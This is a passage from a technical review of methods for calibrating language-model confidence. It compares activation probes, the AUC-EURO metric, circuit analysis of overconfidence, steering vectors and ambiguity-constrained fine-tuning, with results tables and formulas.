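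| Kumaran and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | Rate an answer already given | Stated rating |
| Miao and Ungar | Qwen2.5-7B, base version | Rate its chances before answering | Stated number |
| Teplica and colleagues | Eight models, 2–13 billion parameters | Answer only | Output of a trained probe |

The probe in *SCIURus* predicts how often the model is right, so it corresponds to Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe rather than to stated confidence. *SCIURus* also used causal tracing to find the layers and token positions that matter, while Miao and Ungar used cosine similarity to compare directions within one layer. A single layer can represent accuracy in one direction and stated confidence in another.

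The disagreement between Kumaran and colleagues and Miao and Ungar is more substantial, but their prompts could explain it. A model that rates a finished answer can use that answer, including whether it fits the question, while a model that rates its chances in advance has only the question. The tasks also differ, since Kumaran and colleagues used trivia and Miao and Ungar relied heavily on mathematics. Instruction tuning may also matter. In Kumaran and colleagues' study, the stated confidence of the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B predicted correctness somewhat better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.65.

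The results can also both be true of the same model. Kumaran and colleagues built their confidence vectors only from questions that the model had answered correctly, so those vectors capture differences in stated confidence that don't depend on correctness. They show that this confidence forms near the answer and isn't a copy of the token probabilities, but it could have both properties without matching accuracy. An experiment could settle the matter by measuring the angle between the two directions at the line break after the answer, in one model and on the same questions. It would request the rating before the answer in one condition and after it in the other.

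### Whether the model "knows" when it is wrong

Miao and Ungar conclude that the model already contains a good estimate of its accuracy, and that its stated confidence is poor because it fails to put that estimate into words. Their main evidence is the successful accuracy probe, which does show that the activations contain the information.

The probe's success at predicting correctness doesn't show that the model uses the same information as an estimate of its own accuracy. The probe learned from thousands of questions labeled by whether the model gets them right, so it may have found a signal of doubt or learned that certain kinds of problem are hard for this model. Information can also be present in a model without influencing what it writes. Kumaran and colleagues could read both correctness and stated confidence from the activation at the token just after the line break, but changing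 that activation had no effect on the confidence rating.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) offers some support for the readout view. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Four oracles of 8 to 27 billion parameters had to name a secret word that the other model had learned to conceal, and were right on 17% to 65% of the samples. When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, none gave a useful number, and one was more confident on average when it was wrong.

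Torrielli and colleagues then asked the oracle for one of five labels, from "very low" to "very high", and computed the probability it gave to each label rather than having it write its choice. This recovered some of the signal, so for these oracles, part of the information reaches the output probabilities but is lost when they write a single number. The result may not hold for ordinary models, because the oracles run with another model's activations added to their own. However, Torrielli and colleagues cite similar failures of written confidence in ordinary models.

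For correction, it matters little whether the information counts as knowledge. If a probe can extract it, an engineer can use it.

### Probes as confidence estimators

A probe that predicts correctness estimates the probability that an answer is right. This estimate can replace the token probability or the model's stated confidence as the number shown to the user. Because the probe uses thousands of activations, it can assign different probabilities to two answers with the same original score, which Platt scaling cannot do.

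Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, tested this approach on six open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each output, they collected activations at every layer and averaged them over the output's tokens. They tried three kinds of input:

- the averaged activations from a single layer;
- the cosine similarity between each layer's average and the final layer's, which gives one number per layer;
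- the 10 or 20 principal components of each layer, meaning the directions along which its activations vary most.

Each version also used the output's token probability. The classifier, a random forest that averages the predictions of 500 decision trees, was trained on examples labelled correct or incorrect. ACUTE uses activations from the answer, unlike a probe that uses only the question, so it estimates whether that particular answer is correct rather than the model's general chance of success.

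The labels came from three tasks. On MMLU, an output counted as correct if it named the right option. On APIGen, the model had to write calls to software tools, and a call counted as correct if it approximately matched the reference call. On SciTLDR, the model summarised scientific papers in about 25 words, and a summary counted as correct if it scored at least 0.3 for overlap with a reference summary. This label penalises good summaries that use different words, so the SciTLDR probe learns to predict overlap more than quality.

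#### Scoring usefulness with AUC-EURO

Subramani and colleagues also introduced a measure of how useful a confidence estimate is for deciding whether to trust an answer. Suppose trusting a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as discarding a right one. Then it is best to trust an answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. In general, the threshold *u* is the harm from trusting a wrong answer divided by the sum of the two harms.

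EURO, short for expected utility renormalised by the oracle, compares the decisions made at this threshold with those of a perfect decider:

$$\text{EURO}(u)=\frac{(1-u)\,N_{\text{right, trusted}}+u\,N_{\text{wrong, rejected}}}{(1-u)\,N_{\text{right}}+u\,N_{\text{wrong}}}$$

The ten invented answers from the start provide an example. With a threshold of 0.5, a reader trusts the six answers at 0.8 or 0.9, of which five are right, and rejects the four at 0.4, of which three are wrong:

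$$\text{EURO}(0.5)=\frac{0.5\times5+0.5\times3}{0.5\times6+0.5\times4}=0.8$$

AUC-EURO is the average of EURO over all thresholds from 0 to 1, and a perfect decider scores 1. For these ten answers, it is 0.82. If the model stated 60% for every answer, its ECE would improve from 0.16 to zero, but its AUC-EURO would drop to 0.76. Differences in AUC-EURO tend to look small because a model with accuracy near 50% scores about 0.75 even if it gives its overall accuracy as its confidence for every answer.

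AUC-EURO depends on calibration as well as discrimination because it compares the confidence value directly with the threshold. A strictly increasing correction can therefore raise AUC-EURO, even though it leaves AUROC unchanged. AUC-EURO also weights all thresholds equally, so EURO near the relevant threshold is more useful for a specific decision.

#### What the probes achieved

The table shows averages over the six models. Kernel regression is a post-hoc method that replaces each token probability with the average accuracy of calibration answers that had similar probabilities.

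| Task | Measure | Token probability | Kernel regression | ACUTE, one late layer | ACUTE, 20 components per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | smECE | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| | AUC-EURO | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Tool calls | smECE | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| | AUC-EURO | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Summaries | smECE | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| | AUC-EURO | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

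On tool calls, kernel regression was better calibrated than the probes because it moved nearly all the confidence values close to the model's overall accuracy, but such similar values give little help in choosing which calls to run. The probes spread their values more widely and separated good calls from bad ones. The difference in calibration was not statistically significant, but the gains in AUC-EURO on MMLU and tool calls were.

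Activations added almost nothing on summaries. The noisy labels may be one reason. Another is that a token probability and a probe lead to the same decision if almost every output is too doubtful to trust. When trusting a wrong summary was penalized at least twice as heavily as discarding a correct one, every method scored 0.92, including the uncorrected token probability.

The late-layer figures are from the layer that did best in the last third of the model, so they may slightly overstate performance. The version with principal components avoids this choice by using every layer, and it did about as well.

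Subramani and colleagues also compared ACUTE with Platt scaling on a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. On tool calls, Platt scaling and ACUTE with ten components per layer both had an smECE of 0.025, but AUC-EURO was 0.788 for Platt scaling and 0.865 for ACUTE. The gap was wider when trusting a wrong call was penalized at least twice as heavily as discarding a right one, with Platt scaling at 0.669 and ACUTE at 0.813. Since the two methods were equally well calibrated, ACUTE's gain must come from better discrimination.

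On tool calls with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, versions of ACUTE that used activations or principal components did better with 25 labelled examples than kernel regression or histogram binning did with 1,000, although a classifier with so many inputs might be expected to need far more labels than a method that uses one score. This makes sense if the single-score methods were limited by the information in the score and not by the quality of the fit. The result covers one model on one task, and the difference may not be as clear where activations predict correctness less well, as with the summaries.

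The extra computation is negligible. On the 30-billion-parameter model, writing a tool call took 15.75 seconds on average, and the random forest added 0.00007 seconds.

On MMLU, performance using a single layer was flat over the first 40% of layers, rose until about 65% of the way through the model, and then levelled off. An engineer can therefore take activations from any layer in roughly the last third of the model without losing much performance.

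#### Other inputs to the probe

ACUTE's layer-by-layer similarities are a variation on MICE (2025), an earlier method that Subramani developed with other co-authors for tool-calling agents. MICE decodes text from the intermediate layers and uses its similarity to the final output to estimate confidence. A tool call is more likely to be right if the text decoded well before the last layer already matches it. Subramani and colleagues report that decoding from intermediate layers improved calibration on tool calls. ACUTE takes less computation because it compares the activations directly, without decoding them.

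CCPS, also from 2025, measures stability instead of agreement, on the premise that an answer is doubtful if a small perturbation can overturn it. It slightly perturbs the final hidden states behind an answer, recomputes the output probabilities, and trains a classifier to predict whether the answer is correct from how much those probabilities change.

#### Rescaling a probe's output

A probe's confidence can be miscalibrated and corrected like any other score. Subramani and colleagues fitted Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration to ACUTE's outputs and averaged the results over seven models. Calibration error generally fell and AUC-EURO generally rose, most clearly on summaries. On tool calls, rescaling made almost no difference to the version based on layer similarities, and isotonic regression made it slightly worse.

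The probe better separates correct answers from incorrect ones, and rescaling then adjusts its values to match the observed accuracy. Miao and Ungar also combine these steps, applying isotonic regression to their accuracy probe before using it to decide how strongly to steer.

### Which side of the divide a probe is on

By the definition used so far, a probe is a post-hoc method. It reads the model's activations but changes neither them nor the weights, so the model writes the same answer with the same token probabilities whether or not a probe is attached. Adaptive Temperature Scaling and Thermometer, which also read hidden states, are post-hoc methods too.

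CCPS belongs with the probes even though it alters activations. It alters them only after the model has answered, to see what effect this has, and it leaves the answer unchanged.

What a method reads and what it changes are separate matters, and sorting methods by both is more informative than a single division:

| | Changes only scores or outputs | Changes the model's computation |
|---|---|---|
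| Does not read activations | Platt scaling, isotonic regression | Adding a fixed steering vector |
| Reads activations | ACUTE, Thermometer | Steering each question by an amount that a probe sets |

Whether a method can improve discrimination depends on what it reads. ACUTE can improve discrimination by reading activations, without changing the model. Experiments that test whether an internal intervention improves discrimination should therefore include a probe as a baseline, since any improvement may come from reading the activations rather than changing them.

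Training a probe requires access to a model's activations, so a customer who receives only text from a closed model can't do it, though they can fit Platt scaling to the confidence percentages in that text. The developer can train one and could show its estimate beside each answer. Anyone who trains a probe also has to check that it still works after the weights or the kind of question changes.

A probe doesn't change what the model writes, so a person who reads the answer in a chat window will see only the model's uncorrected stated confidence, unless the developer displays the probe's estimate, edits the text afterwards, or steers the model while it writes. A program that decides whether to run a tool call can use the probe's estimate and ignore the stated confidence.

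## Changing activations or weights to correct confidence

A probe leaves the model's stated confidence unchanged, so researchers have also tried to correct that confidence by changing the computation that produces it. Some methods add the same vector to the activations for every question, some adjust the activations differently for each question, and others retrain the weights.

### Finding the components that raise confidence

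Zhao and colleagues searched for the components that inflate stated confidence in the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. Each model answered a question and then rated its answer from 0 to 99. The questions came from MMLU, NQOpen (a set of Google search queries), and PopQA (questions about facts on famous and obscure subjects).

For each question the model got wrong, they wrote a second prompt, identical to the first except that the correct answer replaced the model's. Any difference between the two runs must therefore come from the answer.

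The rating is a written number, so a small change inside the model may leave it unaltered. Zhao and colleagues instead measured how strongly the logits favoured high ratings over low ones just before the model wrote its rating:

$$D(x)=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{c\in H}z_c-\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{c\in L}z_c$$

Here *H* contains six high ratings from 70 to 99, *L* contains six low ones from 0 to 30, and $z_c$ is the logit of the first token of rating *c*. Raising every logit by the same amount does not change *D*. When the correct answer replaced the wrong one, the change in *D* correlated with the change in the written rating at 0.82 in Qwen and 0.73 in Llama.

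The correct answer raised the rating on some questions and lowered it sharply on others. Zhao and colleagues based their search on the questions where the rating fell, because averaging the two groups would have cancelled both effects. When they searched separately on the questions where it rose, for Qwen on PopQA, none of the top components were among the ten they had found in the first search.

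The Qwen model has 527,743 possible connections between components, too many to test one by one. Zhao and colleagues estimated the importance of each with a method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. For a connection from component *a* to component *b*, the score is

$$\text{score}(a\to b)=\bigl(\text{out}_a^{\text{wrong}}-\text{out}_a^{\text{true}}\bigr)\cdot\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=0}^{4}\left.\frac{\partial D}{\partial\,\text{in}_b}\right|_{x_k}$$

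The bracket is the change in *a*'s output between the two prompts. The derivative measures how strongly *D* responds to a small change in *b*'s input. If the output changes by 2 units and *D* rises by 0.5 per unit, the score is 1. The method averages the derivative over five points between the two runs because a component that is already fully active can matter a lot and still have a derivative near zero.

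Components can be ranked by the total score of their connections. In Qwen, the top ten were almost all MLPs in the last third of the network. In Llama, they also included two attention heads in the middle layers and several early MLPs. The rankings were similar across the three benchmarks.

Because the scores are approximations, Zhao and colleagues checked them by changing the model directly. When they kept only the 2,000 to 3,000 highest-scoring connections, less than 0.6% of the total, the model reproduced at least 70% of the difference in *D* between the two prompts. Removing only the top 3,000 eliminated 74–79% of *D* on PopQA and NQOpen. In Qwen on PopQA, for example, *D* fell from 10.05 to 2.13.

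They also replaced the output of single components at the last token with the output from the correct-answer run. This exposed a weakness in the ranking, because several early MLPs in Llama had high scores but no effect when replaced alone. In Qwen on PopQA, the separate effects of the top ten components added up to 20.3, but replacing all ten together lowered *D* by only 8.5. This is probably because the components pass along the same signal, so testing them separately counts it more than once.

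### Looking for smaller units

An MLP contains thousands of neurons, which makes it a large target for intervention. A sparse autoencoder provides smaller targets. It is a separate network that learns to express each activation vector as a sum of a few "features" from a long list, and many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. If one feature represented the model's confidence, an engineer could reduce it without changing anything else.

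The evidence so far suggests that no single feature carries most of the information about whether an answer is correct. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) examined 24,576 features from the middle of GPT-2 Small and found that only 307 correlated significantly with correctness. The best one explained less than 6% of the variation in correctness, compared with over 35% for linear probes that used the whole activation vector. The comparison slightly favours the probes, because the features came from layer 6 and the best layer for probes was layer 11. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) also reports that removing individual features had a negligible effect on signals of correctness. CORAL uses the activations as a whole to improve both accuracy and calibration.

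These results are consistent with the small circuit that Zhao and colleagues found. The feature studies looked for correctness, while Zhao and colleagues traced stated confidence. Even a circuit of ten MLPs and attention heads can also contain very many features.

### Whether the circuit responds to truth

Zhao and colleagues found their circuit by replacing wrong answers with correct ones, so the circuit might detect errors. To test this, they repeated the search in Qwen on PopQA with other replacements. One question was about Henry Feilden's occupation, which the model gave as "architect".

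| Replacement | Example | Average change in *D* | Top-ten components shared with the original search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 | 10 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 | 7 |

Replacing the model's original answer with a wrong one lowered confidence almost as much as replacing it with the correct one, and through the same ten components. The circuit responds to whether the answer is the one the model originally gave, and hardly at all to whether it is true. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own, but this can't explain the drop here because all the replacements were presented that way. The model seems to favour answers it would produce itself.

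This control covers only questions where the correct answer lowered the rating. On other questions the correct answer raised it, through different components, so the model's rating as a whole does depend on whether the answer is correct.

### The same shift for every question

Zhao and colleagues then changed the top ten components while the model was producing its rating. In mean ablation, they replaced each component's output at the last token with its average output from the correct-answer prompts. In steering, they subtracted a fraction α of the average difference between the two kinds of prompt:

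$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[o(x_i^{\text{wrong}})-o(x_i^{\text{true}})\Bigr],\qquad o(x)\leftarrow o(x)-\alpha v$$

Here *o*(*x*) is the component's output on prompt *x*. Ablation removes the differences between questions in these components' outputs, while steering keeps them and shifts every output by the same amount. Zhao and colleagues computed the averages once from a small set of questions and applied them to the whole benchmark, including questions the model had answered correctly. The table gives ECE.

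| Model and benchmark | Uncorrected | Mean ablation | Best steering | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.374 | 0.103 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.188 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 | 0.8 |

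These are large improvements, especially where the model was most overconfident. Steering also worked on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, reducing its ECE on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068. Ablation was unreliable. On NQOpen, it reduced the same model's ECE only from 0.626 to 0.615. The steering results are somewhat optimistic because Zhao and colleagues picked the best strength using the same questions on which they measured ECE.

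Stronger steering eventually made calibration worse. For the smaller Qwen on PopQA, ECE rose from 0.111 at a strength of 0.5 to 0.170 at 0.8. Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong steering disrupts other computations useful for estimating confidence, or that the average vector fits individual questions poorly.

Steering at a strength of 0.8 had probably simply pushed nearly all the ratings to zero. The ECE and Brier score were both 0.170, exactly what a model would get if it answered 17% of questions correctly and always stated 0% confidence.

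The Brier score also casts doubt on the best result in the table. Mean ablation gave Llama an ECE of 0.018 and a Brier score of 0.161 on PopQA, while steering at 0.5 gave a higher ECE of 0.063 but a lower Brier score of 0.146. Because ablation left so little calibration error, nearly all of its Brier score must come from right and wrong answers having similar confidence. Ablation seems to have matched the model's average confidence to its accuracy but made its confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues do not report AUROC, which would test this directly.

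### Steering towards hedged answers

A fixed shift lowers confidence in right and wrong answers alike. An earlier method varies the shift and acts on the wording of the answer instead of a numerical rating. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, compared two kinds of uncertainty. Verbal uncertainty is how doubtful an answer sounds, as scored by another language model: "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" scores higher than "Bournemouth". Semantic uncertainty is how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question several times. They measured it by semantic entropy, where $p_c$ is the share of samples with meaning *c*:

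$$u_{\text{sem}}=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

Semantic entropy is 0 if ten samples all mean the same thing and 1.61 if they split evenly between five meanings. A model that gives five different answers, each worded confidently, has high semantic but low verbal uncertainty, and Ji and colleagues found many false answers of this kind.

They subtracted the average activations for questions with the most assertive answers from those for questions with the most doubtful ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a vector *r* for each layer. When a detector flags an answer as probably false, the method steers by the gap between the two uncertainties:

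$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha(x)\,r,\qquad \alpha(x)=\min\bigl(\max(u_{\text{sem}}-u_{\text{verb}},\,0),\,\alpha_{\max}\bigr)$$

The method first rescales semantic entropy to between 0 and 1. The steering strength can't be negative, so steering can only add doubt. The table shows averages over TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA.

| Model | False answers that sound confident | Right answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
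| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

Ji and colleagues wanted models to express degrees of doubt instead of refusing, but in two of the four models, most of the drop in confident false answers came from refusals. In the smaller Llama model, confident false answers fell by 10.1 percentage points. About 6.7 points became refusals, and only 3.4 became hedged false answers. Another 2.1 points of correct answers also became refusals. Mistral's drop also came mostly from refusals, while in Qwen and the larger Llama model, more than half came from hedging.

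A control experiment makes the choice of direction look less important. When Ji and colleagues steered the same model along random vectors of the same size, confident false answers still fell from 32.4% to 28.0% on average, over two-fifths of the drop produced by the chosen vector. On TriviaQA, the random vectors did almost as well as the chosen one, with 20.1% compared with 19.0%.

The method is also slow because it needs several samples to measure semantic entropy. Replacing the measured uncertainties with a probe's predictions avoids the sampling, but with those predictions the smaller Llama model still gave confident false answers to 26.8% of questions on average.

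### A target confidence for each question

Miao and Ungar steer the confidence that the model states, and can raise it as well as lower it. They use the accuracy probe described earlier, which predicts from the question alone how often the model would solve it. They adjust the probe's prediction with isotonic regression, then steer the model to state the resulting number.

To build the steering vector, Miao and Ungar asked the model each question with 11 different instructions about confidence, some urging extreme caution and others encouraging it to trust its reasoning. For each question, they took the average activations from runs where the model stated a confidence above 75% and subtracted the average activations from runs where it stated one below 25%. They then averaged these differences across questions. Comparing runs on the same question keeps the vector from picking up differences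 in topic or difficulty.

To measure how much each strength changes the model's stated confidence, they steered the model on validation questions at strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and recorded the average confidence at each one. They can then use these averages to find the strength for any target confidence. In one of their tests, Mistral 7B's average confidence on mathematics problems was 64.7% without steering, 57.2% at a strength of −0.25 and 51.4% at −0.50. If the probe predicts a 54% chance of success, interpolating linearly between the last two points gives a strength of about −0.39.

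The table shows results on MATH, a set of competition problems. SteerConf is a prompting method that asks for confidence under cautious and confident instructions and combines the ratings. The last column is the average distance between the steered confidence and the model's true accuracy on a question.

| Model | ECE, unsteered | ECE, SteerConf | ECE, steered | Average error per question, steered |
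|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.463 | 0.037 | 0.105 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.033 | 0.093 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.195 | 0.107 | 0.118 |

Steering cut ECE by a factor of 3.4 to 10.6, but errors on individual questions shrank less. Mistral's stated confidence still differed from its accuracy by an average of 9 percentage points per question. ECE is lower than this average because errors in opposite directions cancel within each bin.

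These figures depend on an unusual set-up in which the model rates its confidence in a separate run, without solving the problem. For each question, Miao and Ungar averaged 50 ratings and estimated accuracy from another 50 solutions. Only the ratings would be needed in use, and each is short, but a single rating would be noisier than the average they evaluated.

They also scored the average rating against the model's accuracy on the question, whereas most studies score confidence against whether one answer was right. This makes low Brier scores much easier to reach. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, a confidence of 50% has a squared error of 0.25 against any single answer but zero against the model's accuracy. Mistral's Brier score of 0.021 therefore can't be compared with other methods' scores.

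Because the target depends only on the question, a correct solution and a wrong one to the same problem get the same confidence. Steering adds no information to the target. At best, it gets the model itself to output the probe's estimate, which a program could instead print directly. Miao and Ungar did not report how well calibrated that estimate was on its own.

### Intervening only on suspected errors

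*Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes probe-conditioned head intervention, a method that assesses each answer and intervenes in the model only if it finds a problem. The model solves a mathematics problem in a fixed format that contains its reasoning, its answer and a "yes" or "no" to whether it is confident. The same six formatting tokens always separate the answer from the "yes" or "no", and the method intervenes only at those tokens.

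A linear probe reads the residual stream at one of these tokens, in a middle layer, and estimates the probability *p* that a "yes" would be wrong. If *p* is at least 0.5, the method rescales the attention heads in the next four layers:

$$z_h'=\bigl(1+(g_h-1)\,s\bigr)\,z_h,\qquad s=\begin{cases}p & \text{if } p\ge 0.5\\ 0 & \text{if } p<0.5\end{cases}$$

Here $z_h$ is the output of head *h* and $g_h$ is a learned coefficient. If the coefficient is 0.2 and the probe gives 0.9, the method multiplies the head's output by 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. If the probe gives 0.4, the method leaves the head's output unchanged.

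Li and colleagues trained the coefficients and left the model's weights as they were. They used answers for which the model had said "yes". With Δ as the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" before the intervention, and Δ′ as the same gap afterwards, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{wrong}}\bigl[\max(0,\Delta'-m)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{right}}\bigl[\max(0,\,0.7\Delta-\Delta')\bigr]+0.05\sum_h|g_h-1|$$

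The first term pushes the gap for wrong answers below a target *m*. The second applies when the gap for a right answer falls below 70% of its original size. The third keeps most coefficients at 1, so that most heads work as before.

They trained on 5,000 problems and tested on 5,000 others. Confidence here means the probability of "yes" relative to "no".

| Model and position | ECE | AUROC | Wrong "yes" changed to "no" | Right "yes" changed to "no" |
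|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, uncorrected | 0.219 | 0.665 | | |
| Qwen3-4B, last formatting token | 0.117 | 0.903 | 82.2% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, first five tokens | 0.092 | 0.911 | 63.3% | 5.1% |
| Gemma3-4B, uncorrected | 0.263 | 0.768 | | |
| Gemma3-4B, last formatting token | 0.169 | 0.817 | 52.5% | 11.6% |
| Gemma3-4B, first five tokens | 0.236 | 0.821 | 9.5% | 0.7% |

Suppose Qwen answers "yes" 100 times and is right 80 times. Intervening at the last token changes about 16 of the 20 wrong answers to "no", along with about 9 of the 80 right ones. Of the 75 remaining "yes" answers, about 95% are right. But about a third of the 25 changed answers were right, so discarding every "no" loses good answers.

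The method worked less well on Gemma, where the probe also had more trouble separating right from wrong answers. Rescaling heads at the first five tokens had little effect on Gemma until Li and colleagues also restricted attention in the later layers, so that those tokens could attend to nothing before them except the answer. The restriction raised the share of wrong "yes" answers corrected from 9.5% to 40.4%, but also raised the share of right ones damaged from 0.7% to 6.1%. In Qwen, restricting attention without rescaling any heads corrected only 1% of the wrong "yes" answers, so the restriction can't explain the gains by itself.

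Qwen's AUROC rose from 0.665 to 0.903, so its confidence became much better at separating right from wrong answers. No strictly increasing correction of the original probability could achieve this. The new information comes from the probe, but Li and colleagues did not test the probe's own output as a confidence score, so it is unclear whether rescaling the heads improves on the probe alone. They tested only mathematics problems and "yes" or "no" ratings.

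### Fine-tuning along chosen directions

All these methods have to change activations every time the model runs. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) instead builds the correction into the weights. It starts from the idea that a model should be less confident when a question is ambiguous. Its method, DART (direction-aligned regularization for tuning), uses directions related to ambiguity to limit what fine-tuning can change.

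To find the directions, they took 907 pairs of sentences, each with an ambiguous version and a clear one. "John and Anna are married" could mean that they are married to each other or to other people, and adding "to each other" removes the ambiguity. They asked the model whether each sentence was ambiguous and subtracted the average activations for the clear versions from those for the ambiguous ones. They did this separately for four kinds of ambiguity, which gave four directions at one layer.

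The fine-tuning uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that are added to them. If the columns of *V* are the four directions, the matrix

$$P=V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$$

extracts the part of any vector that lies in the space they span, and *I* − *P* extracts the rest. If two directions spanned the floor of a room, *P* would give a vector's shadow on the floor and *I* − *P* its height. For each training question, the loss is

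$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}+\lambda\,\bigl\|(I-P)(h-h_0)\bigr\|^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}$ is the usual log loss on the correct answer, $h_0$ is the original model's activation vector and *h* is the tuned model's. The weight λ is the probability that the tuned model gives to the correct answer. At a probability of 0.2, the loss mostly rewards learning the answer. At 0.9, it mostly penalises moving the activations in any direction outside the chosen space. This should limit overconfidence, because training puts less and less weight on pushing an already high probability towards 100%.

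Nikas and colleagues tested DART on seven models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows results for the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, on AmbigQA, a set of open-domain questions, many of them ambiguous. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its answer, adjusted for length. F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer.

| Method | smECE | AUC-EURO | F1 |
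|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 | 0.540 | 0.554 |
| Steering along an ambiguity direction | 0.458 | 0.599 | 0.504 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 0.127 | 0.777 | 0.628 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 | 0.774 | 0.614 |
| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.778 | 0.596 |

DART had the lowest calibration error, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same 5,000 questions achieved 92% of DART's reduction in error. On AUC-EURO, which measures how useful the confidence is for deciding when to trust an answer, DART was only 0.001 better than ordinary LoRA, and its answers matched the reference answers less well.

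The choice of directions still matters. The ambiguity directions gave lower calibration error than random ones on all three benchmarks in the study, even though the two versions penalise almost exactly the same changes. Each version leaves only four of the model's 8,192 activation dimensions free. On multiple-choice questions, DART was also consistently better calibrated than ordinary LoRA across the models.

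This doesn't show that ambiguity is the reason. Nikas and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try directions for uncertainty or difficulty, which might work as well or better. DART's gains were also smaller for verbalised confidence than for token probabilities.

### Fixed shifts, adaptive shifts and new weights

Adding the same vector to the activations on every question acts roughly like the intercept in Platt scaling. If it moved every confidence by the same amount on the logit scale, the answers would keep the same confidence ranking and AUROC couldn't improve. In practice, the change in confidence can vary between questions because later layers can respond differently to the same vector, but the vector itself contains no information about which answers are wrong.

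An adaptive shift can contain that information because a probe or repeated sampling sets its size. In the one direct comparison, Li and colleagues added a fixed vector at the layer where their probe reads Qwen's activations. It corrected 0.1% of the wrong "yes" answers, compared with 82.2% for the adaptive method. The fixed vector may have been too weak for a fair test, because its length was at most 8 and the activations of such models are often much longer. Nikas and colleagues found that steering on AmbigQA worked best at a strength of twice the average length of the activation vector.

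Nikas and colleagues compared fine-tuning the weights with adding a fixed steering vector to the activations. Fine-tuning produced a much lower calibration error (smECE of 0.090, against 0.458 for steering), but the two methods used different data. Fine-tuning used 5,000 questions with answers, while the steering vector came from sentence pairs unrelated to the benchmark. Steering along ambiguity directions also did not consistently outperform steering along random directions.

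The three kinds of change also differ in what they require. Zhao and colleagues need correct answers to find the components and choose the strength of the shift, but applying it then takes almost no extra computation. An adaptive method has to run a probe or draw extra samples for every question. A fine-tuned model runs without any extra steps, but fine-tuning may have changed any of its outputs.

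### Side effects on the answers

Whether an intervention can change the answer depends mostly on when it acts. Zhao and colleagues and Li and colleagues intervene after the model has written its answer, so accuracy stays the same. The confidence circuit also overlaps little with the one that retrieves facts. In the smaller Qwen model on PopQA, Zhao and colleagues found that the two tasks shared only three of their ten most important components.

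Miao and Ungar ask for the confidence rating in a separate run so that steering doesn't affect the answer. When they had the model solve the problem and rate its confidence in one steered response, accuracy fell further the more they moved the rating. They give no figures for this loss, but it is a practical obstacle because users usually want the answer and the confidence together.

Steering the text of the answer carries the greatest risk. Ji and colleagues' method lowered the share of correct answers by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the model. On AmbigQA, steering towards ambiguity reduced the F1 of Llama 3.3 70B from 0.554 to 0.504.

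Nikas and colleagues give an example of harm from steering that accuracy scores don't capture. They asked a model when the current Dalai Lama was born. Without steering, it chose the correct answer, 1935, with confidence 5 out of 5. With the ambiguity vector added, it chose the same answer with confidence 4, but justified the lower confidence by inventing a fifteenth Dalai Lama born in 1965.

Fine-tuning can improve the answers, since it trains on correct ones. Both ordinary LoRA and DART raised F1 on AmbigQA, and DART hardly changed accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning can also break the output format. With both methods, when Nikas and colleagues asked the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to state its confidence on AmbigQA, many responses lacked a valid answer or a valid rating. They scored each such response as a wrong answer given with full confidence.

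## Experiments that compare the two approaches

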